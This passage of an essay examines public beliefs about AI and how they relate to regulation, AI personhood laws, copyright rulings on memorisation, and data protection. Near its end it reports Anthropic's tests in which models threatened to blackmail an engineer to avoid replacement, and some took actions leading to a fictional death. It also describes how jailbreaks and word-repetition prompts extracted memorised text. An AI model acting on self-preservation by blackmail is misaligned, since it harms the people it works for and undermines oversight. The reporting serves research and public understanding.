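The researchers also measured AI literacy without trying to change it, so they could not show that learning about AI makes people less receptive, though they warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. The closest thing to an experiment on this is the machine video, which made people feel more positive about language models. But five minutes may be too short to dispel a sense of magic, and people can like a technology without choosing to use it.

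The effect may depend on which facts people learn. In a Danish survey by Agergaard and colleagues, 40% of respondents knew that generative AI writes by predicting the next word. Respondents who knew that it takes the earlier conversation into account were more likely to find it welcoming. Those who falsely believed that it draws only on trustworthy sources were more likely to consider it reliable. Correcting that belief might reduce trust in a chatbot's reliability, while teaching people that it uses the earlier conversation might not. However, people could equally have formed the false belief because they already trusted the chatbot.

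A general warning that chatbots make mistakes may add little. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans and found that awareness was wide for failures users can see in the output, such as invented facts. People were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as how developers collect and use data. A better experiment would teach one group how models predict text and another how often a particular chatbot is wrong about a particular subject, then record which answers each group accepts and how many of those are right.

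## Whether beliefs about AI drive support for regulation

Correcting what people believe about AI would change policy only if those beliefs affect the rules they want. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found that AI researchers and the public made similar forecasts but wanted different rules. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative group of 825 US adults. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. They also asked what developers and governments should do about such systems. The answers are relevant to policy because some legislatures have already taken a position on AI sentience.

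### Similar forecasts, different rules

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI system had experience in 2024 (median) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 (median) | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 (median) | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% (median) | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance that AI will never have experience (median) | 10% | 25% |
| Governments should regulate such systems now | 41% | 66% |
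| Developers should never choose to build them | 17% | 41% |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in when they expected AI to have experience. This result combines answers from respondents who gave a probability for each date and respondents who gave a date for each probability. Those who gave dates could not answer "never", so the 2050 estimate may be too early, but this limit applied to both groups.

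The public and researchers expected machines with feelings to arrive at about the same time. This counts against a simple deficit account, which would explain the dispute over regulation by a factual mistake, such as the public wanting rules now because it wrongly expects these machines soon. Persuading the public to adopt the researchers' dates would leave the 25-point gap over regulation almost unchanged. The public also thought it more likely that AI will never have experience, which makes the gap harder to explain because that belief should make regulation seem less urgent.

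People who agree on a forecast can still disagree about what is at stake. Someone weighing the question purely by its consequences would regulate now if:

*p* × *h* > *c*

Suppose a person supports early rules when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that such systems appear, *h* is the harm that early rules would prevent if they do, and *c* is the burden of the rules. Two people both put *p* at 30% and *c* at 2 units. The first puts *h* at 10, so the expected harm prevented is 3, and she wants rules now. The second puts *h* at 5, so the expected harm prevented is 1.5, and he would rather wait.

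The survey gives some evidence that the groups differed on *h*, since more of the public thought that AI with experience would be especially dangerous. That is also a belief about AI, so a more careful deficit account could attribute the gap to a mistaken belief about danger. Defenders of that account would then have to show that the public is the mistaken group, and nobody has yet built a system that could settle the question.

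The groups may also have differed on *c*. Regulation would apply to the researchers' own work, and many of them may expect to benefit from the technology. The public may also be more cautious, as its answers on most of the disputed questions about developers suggest. The groups disagreed mainly about how soon and how strictly to regulate. A larger share of researchers than of the public rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems (78% versus 70%).

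In Pew's 2024 surveys about AI in general, by contrast, experts were far more optimistic than the public but about as worried that regulation would be too weak. Together, the two studies suggest that a single belief, whether about machine experience or AI's benefits, poorly predicts the rules a person wants.

### What went with support in Germany

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looked at many beliefs at once. They used telephone interviews that the German government had commissioned in June 2023 with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. When asked, 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI.

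The researchers analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the variables that depend directly on each other. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data. Three arrows led to support for legal requirements, which gives a simple rule:

P(support | all earlier answers) = P(support | view of EU rules, voting intention, AI in the media)

Given those three answers, knowing a person's age, education or interest in AI doesn't improve the network's prediction of support. The other answers can matter only indirectly. For example, fear that AI will become uncontrollable strongly predicted whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were too weak.

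| Group | Share supporting legal requirements |
|---|---|
| Thinks the EU's rules are not strict enough | 93% |
| Thinks they are appropriate | 92% |
| Thinks they are too strict | 73% |
| Doesn't know | 88% |
| Intends to vote for the left | 94% |
| Intends to vote for the right | 88% |
| Other, including non-voters | 84% |
| Recently saw or heard about AI in the media | 92% |
| Did not | 82% |

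To compare the influences, Cremaschi and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in support each one explains:

share explained = variance between groups' support rates ÷ variance of all answers

The reported shares of variance in support are 32.9% for views of the EU's rules, 13.4% for voting intention, 12.3% for media exposure and 0.5% for how well informed people felt. The order is informative, but the percentages are too high to be shares of the total variance. The variance in support between the four groups with different views of the EU's rules is about 0.0040, and the variance of all the answers is 0.90 × 0.10, or about 0.090, so these views explain only about 4.5% of it. The published figures fit a smaller denominator, the variation in the support that the network predicts. Most of the difference between supporters and opponents therefore remains unexplained.

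The link with views of the EU's rules may also be partly circular, since a person who opposes all legal requirements will call the EU's too strict. These views did not depend much on knowledge of the rules, since only 23% of people had heard of the EU regulation but 92% had an opinion on how strict it was.

The survey behind the 0.5% figure asked people how well informed they *felt* and did not test them, so the figure does not show that knowledge is irrelevant. How much people think they know can differ widely from how they do on a test. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 Americans, 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, these users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for the whole sample.

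### When researchers test knowledge

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average support for regulating AI was well above the midpoint of the scale in every country, and it was higher among people who answered three factual questions correctly. If demands for regulation came from ignorance, people who know more about AI should want less of it.

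The correct answers to those questions were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. A person could get all three right and still believe, as many respondents in the Searchlight poll did, that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. The study therefore links support for regulation to general awareness of AI rather than to an understanding of language models. People who follow the news may learn such facts and also hear more about AI's harms, which would fit the German finding on media exposure.

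People who saw AI as a risk were also more likely to support regulation. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government or technology companies made a significant difference. The trust result fits poorly with the contextual model, which implies that people who distrust AI companies would want more control over them. The ideology result differs from the German result on voting intention. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by views on matters such as income equality and public ownership, and a party can take a position on AI that does not follow from those views.

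In an experiment within their survey, each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

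Because the researchers assigned the features at random, the experiment shows that aiming at safety makes a proposal more popular. It doesn't show that believing AI is risky makes people want safety rules, because the researchers didn't assign beliefs, and people who already favour strict rules may describe AI as risky for that reason. Researchers could test this directly by teaching randomly chosen groups different facts about AI, then asking everyone about the same proposals. They would also need to ask again some weeks later, because a change of opinion that fades by the next day is unlikely to affect a vote.

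### What Americans wanted in 2026

In June and July 2026, 68% of 1,320 American adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four months earlier, 65% had said too little, a difference that could be due to chance. Majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) held this view.

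Support for regulation differed little with AI use. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63% said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used it at all. Given the size of the two groups, chance could explain the gap. Frequent users, as a group, therefore do not oppose regulation, although they were about twice as likely as light users to expect AI to be good for the country.

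Expectations about AI's effects mattered more. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on the early 2026 survey, found that 83% of people who expected very negative effects on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected very positive effects. Support for regulation is thus closely linked to beliefs about what AI will do, which are different from beliefs about how it works. Even if expectations became much more positive, many people would still want more rules, since more than four in ten of the most optimistic already do.

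Many people want regulation from a government that they doubt can provide it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. If this poll and the newer Annenberg one describe the same population, at least 35% of adults must hold both views about the government, because 68% and 67% add up to 135%. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that the government has done too little and also expect its next attempt to be poor.

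Rules that rely on someone other than companies or politicians may appeal to people who distrust both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

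Confidence in the government to regulate AI also changed with the party in power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked such confidence. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Rutgers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI would act in the public interest, which fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. These opposite shifts are hard to explain by what each party's supporters learned about the technology.

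Fear of extinction may be following the same pattern. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This could be the start of a division like the one Kahan and colleagues found over climate change. So far, though, the parties largely agree on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanting AI strictly regulated.

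A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, so the overall concern should not be read as a belief in conscious or rebellious machines. Teaching people that a chatbot has no intentions would not reassure the larger group, who worry more about how other people will use AI.

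Opinion on the pace of development is similarly one-sided. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. This answer can't be scored as right or wrong, because it depends on how much risk a person will accept and how quickly they think laws and workplaces can adapt.

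### From opinion to law

A clear majority of the public can support a policy and still have little effect on legislation. Lundgren and Tallberg compared public preferences with the approaches of the major powers and found that US policy was the least consistent with those preferences, including those of Americans. American respondents favoured safety over innovation and government authority over company authority, while federal policy emphasised innovation and left more to the market.

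The same conflict appears in the debate over how fast to develop AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing development for fear that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

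European policy comes closest to the preferences that Lundgren and Tallberg found, but this match does not show that public opinion produced the law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so public reaction to chatbots cannot have shaped the original design. Earlier concerns about technology may have influenced it, and later opinion may have influenced the amendments, but comparing one survey with the laws of the time cannot show whether either did.

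*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same questions from about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. Across seven kinds of decision, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to people rose from 18% to 26%. Members of the Swiss parliament also began to bring up AI much more often.

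Voters may have prompted the politicians, but ChatGPT could equally have drawn the attention of both groups. News coverage of AI in Switzerland tripled, and politicians read the news too. Parliamentary interventions are also only a step towards legislation, so their number does not measure whether the resulting laws gave the public what it wanted.

Opinion may have more influence where people can see a local cost. The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, while views on regulation barely moved. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. A voter can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without having a view on what a language model understands.

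Voters give politicians a weaker signal on AI in general. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither could do a good job. Because neither party is clearly ahead, either could gain by responding to the public, but neither yet loses many voters to the other by ignoring it. Companies that would have to follow the rules have a stronger reason to press their case, as Andreessen Horowitz did against the California safety bill.

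Better evidence would come from following many legislatures for several years and checking whether changes in opinion came before new laws, after accounting for party control, lobbying and events such as a major accident. Even a strong link might explain only whether a legislature acts. The people who draft a bill decide how it defines a model, what a company must disclose and whether an AI system can be a legal person, and someone who tells a pollster that the government has done too little has not given a view on any of these.

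## How claims about what a model is have entered law

Anyone who drafts an AI law has to define AI, and many US states first ask a committee to study the subject. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the 18 reports that such committees had published. Some reports do not define AI. Definitions of generative AI tend to describe its output rather than how it works. For instance, Illinois described it as "systems that simulate human-produced content", and New Jersey described it as systems that produce new text, images and videos from simple user inputs.

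Migineishvili and colleagues link this vagueness to vague advice, such as the Arkansas committee's proposal to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". But a definition based on output is enough for some laws, such as a rule that fake videos must carry a label, because the rule works the same way whatever kind of program made the video. Such a definition is not enough for a law on copying or on deleting personal data, which depends on what the model's weights contain.

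None of the committees' 18 reports mentioned the welfare or rights of AI systems. None mentioned the risk that AI might pursue goals that conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research documents in the comparison did. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, none of which is among the 18 states with a report, have nevertheless passed laws on whether AI can be a person. Courts and regulators have had to decide whether a model contains its training text.

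### The LaMDA claim

The idea that a language model might have a mind reached a mass audience in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told The Washington Post that LaMDA, the company's dialogue model, was sentient. He published edited conversations in which the model's replies included claims that it was a person and feared being switched off. He also put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer.

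Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the evidence and that the evidence did not support Lemoine's claim. The company suspended him, then dismissed him in July, citing breaches of its data security policies. Most researchers who commented also rejected the claim, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts".

The conversations with LaMDA were weak evidence about whether it was sentient. Google had trained it largely on human dialogue, in which speakers often call themselves people and talk about their fears, so it would probably have produced similar sentences with or without experiences. Current chatbots' denials of sentience are also weak evidence, since developers can train a model to make them.

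Lemoine's claim did not prompt the earliest of the state laws. Idaho's legislature had passed it that spring, before the story became public.

### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name and can, for example, own property or be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the status does not require a mind. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) and Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) deny AI this status without mentioning minds, though some later bills go further.

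| State | Status | Operative words | Claim about minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | AI and other things "shall not be granted personhood" | No |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Government "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | No |
| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, software or "any type of machine" | No |
| Missouri | Bill | AI systems are "non-sentient entities" | Yes |
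| Ohio | Bill | AI systems are "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" | Yes |

Utah's law denying legal personhood to AI was a response to a campaign about the Great Salt Lake and had little to do with chatbots. Campaigners wanted the state to recognise the lake's right to exist, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*. The law lists 11 things that cannot be legal persons, including AI, bodies of water, weather, plants and astronomical objects. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reported that the Senate passed the bill 19–6 on party lines and that an environmental group asked the governor to veto it.

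Other states copied the list. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, finds the same 11 categories in bills from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). The Washington bill followed a local vote to give the Snohomish River legal rights, and its sponsor called the bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". The copying and the Washington bill's origin make these bills poor evidence of what legislators believe about language models.

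The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Representative Cody Maynard, was concerned about AI itself. He wanted to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", such as a crash involving a self-driving car, Public Radio Tulsa (2026) reported. He also mentioned public confusion about whether AI systems are sentient, and said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Edmond Democratic Women's *OK lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). The House passed the bill 94–2, but it stalled in the Senate, as did Maynard's two other AI bills. He said that he had to do "a lot of education" with colleagues, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Legislators in both parties share this concern. A Democrat in Kentucky announced a similar bill in September, which would also stop people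 using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

A rule needs a factual claim only if it would stop making sense were the claim false. Maynard's rule would still make sense if the software in a self-driving car turned out to have experiences, because the company would still have chosen to put it on the road. Similarly, dogs feel pain, but their owners can still have to pay when a dog bites someone.

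A Tennessee bill originally excluded AI from the definitions of "person", "life" and "natural person". Its sponsors cited attempts to run AI systems for public office, companies that appointed robots as chief executives, and suicides among people who had become attached to chatbots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Senator Mark Pody wanted the bill to separate machines from "God-created life". LegiList's *SB 837* records that an amendment removed the definitions of "life" and "natural person". The House passed the remaining exclusion from "person" by 93–2, according to FastDemocracy.

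The amended law addresses AI candidates and robot executives as fully as the original would have. Neither version does much to address the suicides, because defining "person" does not restrict what a chatbot may write to a teenager.

Some arguments about personhood depend on facts about minds. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish personhood like a human being's, which they think requires consciousness, from personhood like a company's, which does not. They oppose both for AI. A legislature that refused AI the human kind only because AI is not conscious would have to reconsider if AI became conscious. That change would not affect a decision to refuse the company kind because owners could use it to avoid responsibility. Legislators also extend personhood on grounds other than present mental abilities. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (California Law Review) notes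 that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have adopted laws declaring embryos people.

### Ohio's declaration

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* covers more than personhood. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid anyone to consider them "to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives.

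Most of the bill concerns who pays for harm. Owners and users would be responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and developers for harm that a defect causes. An AI system could not be liable, own property, marry or serve as a company director. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. The bill would also let injured people pursue a parent company that deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay damages. A company could realistically use such a subsidiary to avoid responsibility under ordinary company law, whether or not the AI system has a mind.

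All of these rules would still work if the committee deleted every word about sentience and consciousness. The declaration matters more to the sponsor's wider purpose. In *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025), Representative Thaddeus Claggett told a reporter that the bill was meant to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient". He based the distinction on the religious belief that God made humans in his own image, which no experiment on a language model could confirm or refute.

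"Forever" is hard to defend as a factual forecast. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, who thought it very unlikely that the systems of 2024 had subjective experience, but a real possibility that AI systems would have it within ten years. The Regulatory Review essay therefore proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that they be reviewed after a major scientific reassessment. A legislature can repeal its own statutes, so Rost overstates the problem in writing that the laws close the question permanently. But repeal takes effort, and an agency that regards the question as settled may not fund or consult research on it. A declaration "for all purposes" would most clearly affect any future proposal to protect AI systems from suffering, which is also where an error would matter most.

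Ohio could avoid the issue by limiting the declaration to liability. A clause requiring courts to treat AI systems as property when deciding who is liable would have the same effect on liability without relying on a theory of consciousness. Law often treats a thing as something it is not. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under the tariff law, although botanists class them as fruit.

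The bill's definition of AI may cause more trouble than its claim about minds. TechNet, an industry group that opposes the bill, objects that the definition could cover almost any rules-based software. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who supports the bill, agrees that it is too broad and would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation. Claggett has promised to tighten it. Scott also wants the bill to refer to consciousness instead of sentience, because animals are sentient but nobody treats them as rational decision-makers. The bill also defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term.

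### Telling users that a chatbot is not human

Disclosure laws rest on a much safer claim, that a chatbot is not human. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled. Washington also requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human, and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the federal GUARD Act, which would require regular reminders that a chatbot is not human.

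These rules depend on the claim that a chatbot is not a human being, which nobody disputes and which is true on any theory of consciousness. A person who thinks otherwise is mistaken about whom they are dealing with.

Scott hopes that such notices will also "help break the illusion of consciousness" that long conversations can create. That seems unlikely, since even Chen and colleagues' video explanation did not make people see less of a mind in the models, and a one-line notice contains much less information. Someone attached to a chatbot may also already know that it is a machine.

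Rules on how chatbots behave more directly address the deaths that worried Tennessee's sponsors. HPPR reports that Connecticut bars a companion chatbot from interacting with anyone under 18 unless its operator has programmed it not to encourage self-destructive behaviour and gives parents tools to manage its use. Such a rule can protect teenagers whether or not they believe the chatbot has feelings.

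### How researchers measure memorisation

The belief that a model stores its training data raises a different problem, because researchers can test it. The usual method is to take a passage that was in the training text, give the model the beginning, and check whether it produces the rest word for word. If the weights are public, researchers can also calculate how likely the model is to do so. For a continuation of 50 tokens, the probability is the product of the probabilities of each token in turn:

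P(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, which would be high for ordinary prose, the whole passage has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. If it gives each one 0.99, the passage has a probability of about 61%. A model that regularly reproduces long passages is therefore not doing so by luck.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13%. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain the difference. It found that models memorise more of a text if it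 appears many times in the training data, and that larger models memorise more than smaller ones.

Companies that keep their weights private train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted books, but this training does not remove the text from the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. For two of the models, they also needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals.

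| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The 4.0% figure for GPT-4.1 is a minimum, because the model eventually refused to continue, and a refusal does not show what the weights contain. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the figures illustrate what memorisation can look like more than they predict what any current product will do. The figures also come from one of the most widely copied novels in the world.

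No model could hold its whole training text in this way. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on about 37 tokens of text per weight, or about 150 characters at roughly four characters per token. A weight is usually stored in 16 bits, which is enough for two characters. Compression can shrink English text several times over, but not seventyfold. People who think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database are therefore wrong about most of what it produces, though they are much closer to the truth about passages a model has memorized, such as the first chapter of *Harry Potter*.

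### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In November 2025, courts in Germany and England ruled a week apart on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence and answered different questions. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* nevertheless presents them as opposites.

| | GEMA v OpenAI, Munich | Getty Images v Stability AI, London |
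|---|---|---|
| Output of the model | Text | Images |
| Evidence about the weights | Short prompts produced the lyrics of well-known songs | Getty did not argue that the weights held copies |
| Question | Are memorised lyrics a reproduction? | Can a model that holds no copy be an "infringing copy"? |
| Answer | Yes | No |
| Appeal | Pending in June 2026 | Permission granted in December 2025 |

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, Meese's (2025) summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, says that a prompt as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos" convinced the judges that the model had memorised the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised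 lyrics were "often close to 100%", which is the pattern that researchers look for.

The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models and added that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail", in the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Under German law, anything that can make a work perceptible to the senses, directly or with a technical aid, is a reproduction. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that it therefore did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. On this reading, OpenAI's public statement that its models keep no copies of their training text is not a defence.

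The judges accepted that an exception for text and data mining covers the collection of training data, but not lyrics that stay in the finished model, Meese notes. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that they also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output, and found it negligent because it had known about memorisation since at least 2021. The order bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter could stop the chatbot from displaying the lyrics but would not change the weights. The appeal is before Munich's Higher Regional Court, Hogan Lovells reports.

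Some copyright specialists think the judges misunderstood the technology. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* accepts that models can memorise text but objects to the word "storage", and Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (2025) argues that the ruling mistakes training for copying. These critics have a point if people read the ruling as a description of models in general, but for these nine songs their objection is mostly about vocabulary. A singer who knows "Atemlos" by heart has not made a copy in law, but nobody can duplicate the singer's memory, whereas OpenAI can duplicate its weights and send them to a data centre with the lyrics in them.

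In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its claim about training before the judgment because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country, since making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She held that an infringing copy must contain a copy or have contained one, and that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works".

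Under her reasoning, an English court could still find that a language model contains a copy if a claimant showed that it could output a whole song on request. Such evidence can exist for image models too. In 2023 researchers extracted only about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, after trying the 350,000 images that were most often duplicated in its training data.

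In Kadrey v Meta, decided in June 2025, an American court did not consider whether the weights were copies, Taylor Wessing notes. It treated memorisation only as a possible threat to book sales and found little evidence of it. That finding fits the measurements, because the first-named claimant wrote *Sandman Slim*, the novel of which Llama had memorised almost nothing. The publisher of *Harry Potter* would have had much stronger evidence of memorisation.

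On 31 July 2026, GEMA won most of its case in the Munich court against Suno, whose model generates music. A central question was whether the AI stores the songs (Tageblatt, *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*, 2026). The judges again found that it does, and Suno must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). They compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still reproduce the work, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter.

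The comparison, like the slogan "a blurry JPEG of the web", fits a song that the model can reproduce recognisably, but not the model as a whole. Opening a JPEG shows the entire picture, somewhat degraded, whereas most of a model's training data cannot be recovered with any prompt.

### Personal data in the weights

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to correct or erase the personal data it holds about them. These rights could apply to a model's weights if the weights contain personal data. Otherwise, they apply only to the text that goes into and comes out of the deployed system.

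In its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns these into numbers that record general relationships, so a person's name is no longer there as a unit. The authority knew that attackers had extracted training data but doubted that this proved storage, and thought that such attacks might take disproportionate effort. On this view, a company that merely kept a model on its servers would not be processing personal data, even if the developer had broken the law in training it.

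The argument from tokens fails because "Atemlos" also went into training as tokens, and a one-line request was enough to reproduce it. Extraction doesn't always take great effort. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200, in some cases by asking it to repeat a single word forever. Some of the passages included people's contact details.

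In *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data from it and of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

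Under this test, the result can differ for two people whose data is in the same training set. A chatbot can give a head of government's date of birth because thousands of web pages contain it, but it probably cannot give the birthday of someone whose name appeared once on a sports club's website. The Board expects developers to back up such a judgment by documenting the tests they ran and the steps they took to prevent extraction.

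Deleting a person's data from a model is harder than deleting a record from a database. No single weight holds a fact such as someone's birthday, and developers have no reliable way to remove one fact while leaving everything else unchanged. They can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or block the answer with a filter. A legislator who promises people that they can have their data deleted from a model has to decide whether blocking the answer is enough.

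## Whether public beliefs affect the use of safety research

Research on how AI models behave can reach legislators through news stories, briefings from companies and campaign groups, or government bodies that run their own tests. These sources can leave out details that a reader needs to judge an experiment. This happened with a well-known 2025 finding that models in a simulated office often resorted to blackmail.

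### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic first reported the test in its documentation for its model Claude Opus 4. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails showed that the company planned to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers also encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses. The model could accept replacement or threaten to expose the affair, and in most runs it made the threat.

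In June 2025 Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. Nolan gives blackmail rates for five of them: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a harsher scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models took actions that led to a fictional executive's death.

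Anthropic also stated the main limit of the whole study. Its researchers had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options, such as raising the problem with someone. The percentages therefore apply to this situation and not to office work in general. The number of cases to expect in real use is roughly:

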